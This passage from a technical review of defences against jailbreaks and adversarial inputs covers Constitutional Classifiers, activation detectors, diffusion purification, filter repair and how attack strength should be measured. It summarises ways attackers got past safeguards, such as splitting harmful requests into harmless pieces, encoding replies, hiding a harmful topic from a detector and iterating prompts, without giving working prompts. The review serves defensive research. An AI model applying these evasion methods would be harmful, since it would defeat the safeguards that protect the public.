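Detectors that read activations can fail in a similar way. JBShield, whose developers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, flags a prompt only if the activations show signs of both a harmful topic and a jailbreak. An attacker therefore needs to suppress only one of them. The attack in *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) hides the harmful topic and leaves the signs of a jailbreak in place. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average against a small Llama model.

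Derya and Sunar built a replacement that checks 15 measurements of how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, taken from several layers and positions in the prompt. The attacker has to weaken that inclination to jailbreak the model while keeping all 15 measurements normal to avoid detection, and these two aims conflict. Their best adaptive attack on the new detector succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. The result is promising, but only its designers have attacked the detector so far.

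### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are designed to block jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of both, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and jailbreaks. They then fine-tune two language models on this data, one to check prompts and one to check replies. The reply classifier updates its score at every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

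The first paper's two main results come from different systems. For the human test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Participants were told how the system was built. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, and none found a method that got the prototype to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for it to be deployed.

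The practical version covered only chemical weapons and was evaluated with automated tests. It cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%, but refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing power. Some of the jailbreaks targeted classifiers of this kind, but nobody adapted them to this version, so these results are weaker evidence than the human test.

Anthropic's deployment of the prototype also had a flaw that let the system release up to 128 tokens after the reply classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak depended on this. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier had worked, but an attacker would still have received the released text.

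#### What broke, and what replaced it

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers later got past this design in two ways. Some split a harmful request into many harmless-looking pieces and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in a code that looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the prompt. Both methods made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

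The developers responded by having one classifier read the reply together with the prompt. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they let a cheap classifier check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe on the activations of the guarded model, which the model has to compute anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model, and the system then combines their scores:

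final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack each version. They counted a serious weakness when one method answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table gives each version's computing cost relative to the earlier design with separate prompt and reply classifiers:

| Version | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
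|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings are large and well supported, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The target questions and payments also changed between some of the tests.

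Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Attackers in the paid test of the third version also found none, but experts outside that programme later found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. So if one group of attackers finds no universal jailbreak, even a large and motivated group, that does not show that a stronger group would fail.

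A refusal rate of 0.05% means about 500 refusals in a million requests, and some of the refused requests may be real attacks. Scientists may be refused more often than average. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

These classifiers probably did better than the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke partly because their task is narrower. An attacker needs long, accurate answers to many questions on a restricted subject, and the classifier can inspect each answer as the model writes it. A prompt injection may succeed with only one ordinary-looking action. The classifiers are also much larger than those filters. The success rates are not comparable, because Nasr and colleagues counted each injection that worked, while Anthropic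 counted methods that worked on most of a set of questions.

### When detectors fail together

A developer can use several detectors and hope that one catches what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two detectors that see the same inputs:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

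Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each detector misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each detector misses 10% of 1,000 attacks:

| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

Developers who multiply the two miss rates assume the case in the first row. Even in that case, an attacker needs to find only one of the ten successful prompts if they can reuse it.

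Cunningham and colleagues checked the correlation on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers. Their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. They chose the best mix of scores on the same data they used for the comparison, so the advantage may be somewhat overstated. The attackers also hadn't targeted the combination in those exchanges. The human test of the finished system is better evidence that it works.

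Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and attacked them individually and in combination, using 100 harmful requests. With no safeguards, an automated search succeeded on 74% of requests. A guard model, a second language model trained to recognise harmful content, cut this to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no detectable difference. One of those five, a linear probe, blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 optimised ones.

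The guard model looked much weaker against a different attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts and made about a thirtieth as many attempts. This attack succeeded on 22% of requests with no defence and on 19% with the guard model. The automated search had only added sentences around each request, and the guard model flagged the result as a jailbreak. The second attacker rewrote the request itself until it seemed harmless.

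Alotaibi and Ahmed also looked for pairs of safeguards that shared a weakness. Excluding the guard model, which rarely failed under the automated search, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same search with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, which falls within that range. Most of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is in place, so the study could not show that any two safeguards shared a weakness.

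They then attacked six safeguards at once, without the guard model, and the combination let through 57% of requests. The best of the six alone had let through 65%, so the extra layers helped. But they helped less than a developer might expect from the separate tests, in which the search had beaten all six on 47% of requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance may explain much of it. An attack that succeeds on a request in one run may fail in the next. By the formula above, two undefended runs that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%. Counting only the requests on which the attack succeeded in every separate test therefore makes a combination of safeguards look safer than it is, even if the safeguards do nothing.

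The combined safeguards also refused more harmless requests than estimated, and chance cannot explain the difference because the results were identical in all three runs. On 100 harmless requests, at least one of the seven safeguards caused a refusal on 60 when each was tested separately. All seven together refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the instructions instead of simply blocking requests, and together they made the model refuse requests that it would have answered with either one alone. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, chosen to look suspicious, the seven safeguards together refused 398.

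## Can a system recover after an adversarial input gets through?

Methods that correct an attacked input do well when the attacker doesn't expect them, but much less well otherwise. In its designers' tests, the best-known method for images kept about 71% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified under attack. Stronger attacks have since cut that to between 3% and 48%, depending on what the attacker is allowed to do. There is much less evidence about repairing a system after an attack. Developers can train a filter to block a new jailbreak using a few examples of it, but only if they notice it, and the attacker can then look for another.

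### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. To create a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean pictures before classifying them. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Add a moderate amount of random noise to the incoming picture.
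2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step computes:

noisy picture = √α × picture + √(1 − α) × noise

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains. If α is 0.9, each pixel value keeps about 95% of its size and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually store pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where an attacker's change of 8/255 becomes about 0.06. The noise at each pixel is therefore about five times as large as the attacker's change.

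Nie and colleagues proved that attacked and clean pictures become statistically more alike as noise is added. A generator trained only on clean pictures should then fill in the details that a clean picture would have. But the proof does not establish how much of the attack remains at a given noise level. The attacker's changes add up across pixels while random noise mostly cancels, as in the linear cat classifier. Over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the attacker's combined change in this example is still about ten times as large as the noise in the same direction. More noise would hide the attack better but also destroy more of the picture.

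Purification seemed promising because it doesn't require knowing the attack or retraining the classifier. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure, a purification method, with a model adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks. The adversarially trained model had 49.0% robust accuracy against L-infinity attacks, but only 19.2% against L2 attacks and 4.8% against an attack that slightly warps the image. DiffPure had 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same attacks.

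In Nie and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 test, which allowed changes of up to 8/255, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% and a clean accuracy of 89.02%. The best model of the same design adversarially trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of 65.24%. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 40.93% to 44.39%, depending on the classifier. They attacked only 512 images from each dataset because the attacks took so much computation, and they acknowledged that purification was too slow for real-time use.

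### Getting a gradient through the purifier

A white-box attacker needs the gradient, which measures how each pixel of the original picture affects the classifier's output after purification. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: the gradient can vanish or explode, the purifier is random, and the computation needs too much memory. The usual method stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so 100 steps need about 100 times as much memory as one.

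Researchers have tried several ways around the memory problem:

- BPDA can treat the purifier as if it left the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this is a fair approximation for blurring or JPEG compression, but a poor one for diffusion purifiers, which alter the structure of even clean pictures.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, recovers the gradient by solving a second equation that runs from the purified picture back to the noisy one. It needs little memory, but numerical errors can spoil the result.
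- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the whole gradient fits in memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, introduced this approximation.
- Checkpointing saves the picture after each step and recomputes the rest when the gradient needs it. It gives the exact gradient if the code is right.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the earlier checkpointing code. In some cases, a rounding difference probably made the denoiser run at slightly different noise levels on the forward and backward passes. They corrected the errors and attacked DiffPure again. The table shows how its measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed, always with a limit of 8/255:

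| Evaluation | Attack and gradient | How the test counts success | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, adjoint | One purification | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate | One purification | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact | One purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact | Any of ten purifications fails | 17.19% |
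| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact | Majority of ten purifications fails | 39.45% |

Lee and Kim's two results are the clearest evidence that the first figures were too high, because the two tests differ only in how they calculate the gradient. AutoAttack, the standard test, left 63.60% in their evaluation, so it was much weaker here than PGD averaged over 20 random draws. Kassis and colleagues got 48.05%, slightly higher than Lee and Kim's result, but they used only ten attack steps, compared with 200.

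GDMP, another purifier, uses the input image to guide denoising. Its robust accuracy fell further, from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with Lee and Kim's surrogate.

### A random defence gives the attacker more chances

DiffPure draws new noise every time, so the same attacked picture may fail once and succeed the next time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that testing a single purification therefore understates the risk. Suppose an attacked picture fools the classifier after 15% of purifications. A single test will probably record a failed attack, but an attacker who submits the picture ten times has a good chance of at least one success:

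1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

Whether this matters depends on the application. A login system can block someone after a few failed attempts, while a spammer can keep sending the same picture. The defender can also purify ten copies of each picture and use the most common label. The picture in this example would then almost never fool the classifier, but every classification would take ten times as much computation. Even with this majority vote, DiffPure's 39.45% is below the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for the 2018 adversarial training method, though the networks and test pictures differ.

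Kassis and colleagues also tested MimicDiffusion, which builds a new picture from pure noise and uses the incoming picture only as a guide. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. The incoming picture affects the result only through this guidance, and standard software does not compute that part of the gradient by default. When Kassis and colleagues included it, robust accuracy fell to 25.78% under majority vote, and to 2.73% when a single failure among 128 purifications counted as a successful attack.

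### Smooth changes survive purification

Many attacks leave fine speckle on a picture, which added noise easily masks. Kassis and colleagues used a low-frequency attack that spreads changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels. They limited the changes with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Against this attack, DiffPure kept at most 3.13% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting.

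This attack undermines the claim that purification protects against unforeseen kinds of attack, which was the method's main attraction. It does not refute DiffPure's claim about changes of up to 8/255, because it works under a different limit. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help, as the attack still reduced accuracy to 0.78%.

Kassis and colleagues attribute these failures to the denoiser itself being a neural network. An attacker with an accurate gradient can alter the picture so that the denoiser adds features of the wrong class. The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also suggest that purifiers seldom restore the original picture. They mostly smooth the attacker's changes or redirect their effect.

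### Newer purifiers

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) repeatedly adjusts the input picture until it agrees with denoised versions made at several noise levels. The heavily noised versions supply the overall structure, and the lightly noised ones supply the detail. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.27% under PGD with a simplified gradient, but 71.09% on 128 pictures under a version of AutoAttack that followed the full process.

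A variant that also uses a learned model of typical adversarial changes kept 87.50% accuracy in the fuller test. It kept 90.10% under the low-frequency attack, which reduced a DiffPure baseline to 0%, but that test used only 64 pictures. If these figures are right, the variant far exceeds the RobustBench record of 73.71%, even though its classifier never trained on attacked pictures. Other attackers still need to confirm the results, because the fuller test used AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found weaker than PGD against randomized purifiers, and its sample of 128 pictures leaves a margin of error of about six points.

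Purifiers face further difficulties when they protect an AI agent. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that picks one of five products on a shopping page. The attacker alters the photograph of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. Each pixel value can change by up to 64/255, which is visible, but people can still recognise the product.

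| Defence | Share of correct choices, attacker unaware of the defence | Share of correct choices, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purifier (DC-4) | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same purifier with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |

With the extra noise, accuracy on clean pages fell only slightly further, by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. The results come from 60 pages, and the 95% interval for the 57.5% figure runs from 45% to 70%. Lin and colleagues describe the purifiers' results against the informed attacker as upper bounds. Their attack averaged the gradient over only two random draws per step, so a more thorough attack might do considerably better.

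The purifier can also damage what the agent needs to read. Diffusion purifiers usually shrink a picture to the size their generator was trained on, which lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points, even with no attack. Purifying the picture in overlapping tiles at full size reduced the loss to 4.0 points. Speed is now less of a problem. DC-4 takes about a second to purify a shopping page once, compared with 46 seconds for the original 200-step version.

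### Correcting the model's representation

A system can also leave the picture unchanged and correct the embedding, the list of numbers that a model computes from it. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) does this for CLIP, which labels a picture by finding the text whose embedding points in the direction most similar to the picture's.

ATAC makes five altered copies of each picture, one flipped and four rotated, and measures how each alteration shifts the embedding. Clean pictures tend to shift in scattered directions. Attacked pictures tend to shift in a common direction, because each alteration disrupts the attack in a similar way. ATAC measures the agreement as:

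τ = average over the copies of cos(shift of the copy, average shift)

For example, in a two-dimensional embedding, five shifts of equal length pointing at −20°, −10°, 0°, 10° and 20° would give a τ of 0.97. Shifts pointing at −80°, −40°, 0°, 40° and 80° would give 0.58. ATAC corrects the embedding only when τ exceeds 0.85. It uses the average shift to estimate the direction back to the right answer, then moves the embedding in that direction by seven times the average shift's length.

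Under ordinary PGD with a limit of 4/255, ATAC correctly labelled an average of 80.94% of attacked pictures across 13 datasets, but only 60.20% of clean pictures. An attack should not make a classifier more accurate, so Su and Balogh investigated why this one did. PGD pushes the embedding directly away from the correct label, so the direction of the push reveals that label. ATAC estimates the direction and reverses it.

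Their experiments support this explanation. On six of the datasets, ATAC's accuracy fell from 81.36% to 35.44% when PGD targeted a particular wrong label instead. When they raised ordinary PGD's perturbation limit to 127.5/255, accuracy rose to 88.74%. No classifier should do better than guessing at that limit, so the result fails one of the basic checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend. These results show that ordinary PGD is the wrong attack for testing ATAC.

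Su and Balogh then built two attacks that take the correction into account. One tries to keep τ low so that ATAC doesn't change the embedding. The other triggers the correction and searches for an image that CLIP still mislabels afterwards. On a different group of six datasets, average accuracy fell from 76.67% under ordinary PGD to 24.25% under the first attack and 7.21% under the second.

ATAC's true robust accuracy is probably well below 7%, because each attack ran for only ten steps and an attacker could try both attacks on every picture and keep whichever worked. Su and Balogh call the measured robustness nontrivial, and it exceeds the 1.28% that a rival correction method kept under its own adaptive attack.

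### Repairing a filter after a new jailbreak

If correction fails, the developer can still change the system so that the attack stops working, which is the kind of recovery that Dai and colleagues argue for. *Rapid Response* (2024) applies the idea to jailbreaks. The developer accepts that some will get through and tries to block each new kind soon after it appears:

1. Find a few examples of the new jailbreak.
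2. Generate many variants of them, a step called jailbreak proliferation.
3. Train the model's filter on the variants.

Suppose someone gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. A filter trained on that one prompt might learn to block only that story. The developer can instead use a language model to write hundreds of versions with other plots, styles and harmful requests, so that the filter learns what they have in common.

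The paper's benchmark, RapidResponseBench, tests updated filters on jailbreaks similar to the observed examples, on less similar ones, and on harmless prompts. Training the filter this way substantially reduced the attack success rate for both groups of jailbreaks and modestly increased refusals of harmless prompts. Proliferation was important for making training on so few examples effective. This is good evidence that a filter can learn from a few attacks.

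Unseen variants are easier to stop than an attacker who expects the update. That attacker can query the new filter and revise the jailbreak until it works again, as Nasr and colleagues did with other filters. The attacker can also keep a jailbreak private or use it only on valuable targets, so that the developer has no example to learn from. *Rapid Response* lists real-time jailbreak detection as a subject for further research.

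Repeated repairs can also make a filter less useful. If each update wrongly blocks another 0.1% of harmless requests, 20 updates could together block up to 2%. A developer who compares each update only with the previous version might not notice the total increase.

### Have repairs held up in practice?

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers offer some of the best evidence on whether a repaired filter withstands new attacks. After attackers got past the first design, Anthropic paid people to attack the repaired version, and these attackers could adapt to the repair. They found serious weaknesses about half as often as before, but that rate is based on only two findings. If the repair had made no difference, attackers would still have found two or fewer in about a fifth of tests that size.

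OpenAI has also fixed known weaknesses. Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks work far less often against GPT-5.6 Sol than against GPT-5.1. OpenAI also updated GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio found that an early variant rarely refused harmful requests without its outer filters. Neither example measures how quickly a developer can repair a system that attackers are already exploiting, because the first compares two different models and the second concerns a problem that testers caught before release.

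To measure repair in a deployed system, a developer would need to record when attackers first used the weakness, when the developer learned of it, when the fix reached users and when someone retested the system. The retest matters because a quick fix may fail. If a tester finds on 2 April that a small change of wording gets past a fix released on 25 March, the system has not recovered.

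## How strong should the test attacker be?

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Two testers can report very different results for the same model if one allows the attacker a single attempt and the other allows 100. Attackers also differ in skill, computing power and what they know about the defence. How strong the test attacker should be depends on the claim being tested. A researcher who claims that a defence works needs to test it against the best attackers available and give them a generous budget, while a company that claims its product is too expensive to attack needs to measure how much an attack costs.

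### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every case is equally easy to break, and this is rarely true. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests, and one attempt on each breaks one request on average. The same result could come from very different models:

| Chance of success per attempt | Requests broken after 1 attempt each | Requests broken after 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
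| 1% for every request | 1 | 63 |
| 10% for ten requests, zero for the rest | 1 | 10 |
| 100% for one request, zero for the rest | 1 | 1 |

Real models usually fall in between. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) examined Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends many random variations of a request and needs only one to work. Random character changes succeeded in 4.28% of attempts on a Gemma model. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, 100 attempts would have broken about 99% of the requests, but they broke 62%.

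The strength of a 100-attempt attack also depends on what the attacker varies. On a Llama model protected by the SAGE defence, 100 attempts with altered characters succeeded on 3% of requests. When the attacker instead disguised the requests as computer code, single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time and 100 attempts succeeded on 67% of requests.

The order of attempts matters most when the budget is small. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tried jailbreaks from a library of 30 on GPT-5.2, starting with those that had worked best in the past. The first attempt succeeded on 36% of requests, and at least one of the first five succeeded on 77%, compared with the 89% expected if each attempt had an independent 36% chance of success. When a language model chose the order for each request, the rates rose slightly, to 39% and 79%. The gain was larger when GPT-5.2 had a defence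 that tries to reconstruct the intent behind a prompt, at 19 percentage points for the first attempt but only five points for the first five.

Whether successes are independent matters less to an attacker who cares about the total number of victims. If an attacker emails an injection to 10,000 people whose assistants each follow it 1% of the time, the expected number of victims is 100, even if the successes are correlated.

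### Attackers who learn from their failures

Attempts also depend on each other when the attacker learns from them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) studies this with a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In each scenario, one language model does a task, such as assessing a research paper, and another tries to make it break a rule, for instance by revealing a password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers the earlier ones, while the defender starts each round with no memory, like a chatbot in a new session.

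Jain and colleagues had three models attack and defend in every combination, five times per scenario, which gave 945 contests:

| Defender | ASR, first round only | ASR, up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues gave slightly different 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. By either set of figures, a test that stopped after one round would have missed nearly all the failures. Success rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more.

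Memory made a large difference in a follow-up test on three scenarios, where the attacker had 15 attempts per contest. It won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when it couldn't. A tester who ran only the attacker without memory would have seen 540 failed attempts and no sign that the same attacker could win about a third of the contests with memory.

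An attacker's success rate can also depend on the defender's memory. In another test, the attacker won 57.4% of contests against defenders with no memory and 31.5% against defenders that remembered earlier rounds. A tester who runs the whole attack in one long conversation may therefore overestimate the robustness of a public chatbot, because a real attacker can usually open a new session.

Jain and colleagues also replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs worked again in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% of trials on the other two models. A new model can therefore look robust against a collection of old attacks merely because those attacks suited a different model.

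Different attackers find different weaknesses. The three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But they had three times as many contests, so some of this gain may come from the extra attempts.

The overall rates hide large differences between scenarios. In a larger test with 60 contests per defender, Opus 4.6 gave away the secret password in 30 and Gemini in three. When the attacker forged a change to a paper's review scores, Gemini accepted it in 26 contests and Opus in none. An attacker who can choose the task will choose the one the model handles worst.

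### Whether a defence can be broken, or at what cost

Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, and with a tight limit the results would depend partly on the attacker's resources. In practice, their search attack needed little computing power, since it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed per case.

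Their results also roughly show how much work each defence added for the attacker. For agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find a working injection with no defence, 14 with spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with the PIGuard filter. These medians exclude failed searches. PIGuard also stopped the attack in 29% of cases, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

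Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that evaluators should directly measure the effort an attack takes. If one model fails on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts records a 100% attack success rate for both. Analysts in traditional security instead use the work factor, the effort needed to break a system, and consider whether a realistic attacker could manage it.

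They measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This puts very different attacks on one scale. A single step of their gradient attack tests 128 candidate suffixes, while a step of a template attack only puts the request into a ready-made disguise and collects one reply. For a limit of λ steps, they calculate two quantities:

- R(λ), the risk: the share of attacks that succeed within λ steps.
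- C(λ), the compute: the average number of FLOPs per attack, counting each attack up to its first success or to step λ.

The risk-compute curve plots R against C as λ increases. The compute to 50% risk is the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) is at least 50%.

Suppose someone attacks 100 requests and every step costs 10 teraFLOPs, or 10 trillion operations. The first step breaks 30 requests and the second breaks 25 more. After one step, the risk is 30% at a cost of 10 teraFLOPs. After two steps, the risk is 55%, and the average cost is:

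(30 × 10 + 70 × 20) ÷ 100 = 17 teraFLOPs

Compute to 50% risk is therefore 17 teraFLOPs. If a defence raised it to 170 teraFLOPs, an attacker would need ten times as much computation for the same result.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten small open models in June 2026, with at most ten steps per attack. The table shows how many teraFLOPs of compute the attack needed to reach 50% risk for five of them. "Never" means the attack did not reach 50% within ten steps.

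| Model | Gradient attack | Repeated rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Never | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights, extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The gradient attack took twenty times as much effort on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while the template attack took less than three times as much. Attackers can choose whichever method takes the least effort, so the larger model is far less protected than it appears from the first column. Extra safety training made Qwen3 somewhat harder to attack with ordinary language but easier to break with gradients. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used only natural-language attacks.

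Some of the twentyfold increase comes from measuring the attacker's effort in computation. Each step against the larger model takes several times as much computation, even if the model is no harder to fool. An attacker who pays a company for each query, or uses a free chatbot, doesn't bear the cost of that computation directly. The larger model did resist better in one respect, since the gradient attack's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%.

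The metric can also show how robustness changes during training. For Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion weights, the compute to 50% risk under the template attack was 52.4 teraFLOPs after the stage in which the model learns from example answers, and 25.7 after the final stage of reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only the finished model would not know that attacking an earlier version took twice as much compute.

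The measured compute for an attack is an upper bound, just as measured robust accuracy is, because someone may find an attack that needs less compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues used three general-purpose attacks and adapted none of them to a particular defence, so their figures probably overstate the compute a skilled attacker would need. FLOP counts also leave out human labour.

Which of the two approaches matters more depends largely on whether attackers can reuse a successful attack. If a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find but 1,000 people can use it, it costs $10 per person. Nasr and colleagues' approach is then safer, because the initial cost won't deter attackers for long. If every attack needs fresh work and earns the attacker $5, a defence that raises the cost to $50 per attack is useful even though it can be broken.

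Evaluators have begun to estimate such costs for deployed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research organisation, tried to jailbreak four leading models into reliably helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break. A dollar estimate is easier to compare with an attacker's likely gains than a FLOP count is, but it still depends on which attacks the evaluator tried.

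### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared people with automated search on 29 cases, each combining a task, a model and a defence. People collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 69%.

The comparison favours people because up to 500 participants could try each case and only one had to succeed, whereas the search ran once per case. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would help the search considerably, since its results vary a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two cases more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So although the result is good evidence that a large crowd beats one run of this search, it is weak evidence that a typical expert does.

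Automated attackers can also outperform people. OpenAI's trained attacker GPT-Red, which had practised extensively on this kind of task, broke far more scenarios on GPT-5.1 than people did. But Jain and colleagues point out that people can try strategies that a language model refuses to write because of its safety training.

#### What competitions measure

Public competitions attract many people with different ideas, but the share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of robustness. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against one Gemini 2.5 Flash agent with no defence, and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter in place. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. The organisers gave higher scores and a $200 prize for shorter successful prompts, so participants had a reason to resubmit attacks that already worked. Also, some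 participants were beginners or sent many poor attempts. Reporting whether anyone succeeded, and how much work it took, is more informative.

Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which participants submitted programs instead of prompts. Each program controlled the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, as either attacker or defender. In 18,422 contests on scenarios the participants had not seen, the success rates of the best and worst attacking programs differed by 23.3 percentage points. Naming the attacking model is therefore not enough to describe a test attacker, because its instructions and how it uses earlier replies can matter as much.

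#### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. The UK government's announcement of the institute's findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, though the experts still broke every system they tested.

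The extra protection varies by type of misuse. Davies reports that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, so a single figure for a whole model would be misleading. Models that scored well on general ability tests were hardly more resistant than others, and Davies attributes the gains in resistance to deliberate work on safeguards.

Expert time reflects skill and persistence, which FLOPs don't measure. But seven hours is only one working day, which many criminals and any hostile government could spend on an attack. The figure also depends on the experts, who get better with practice and build reusable tools.

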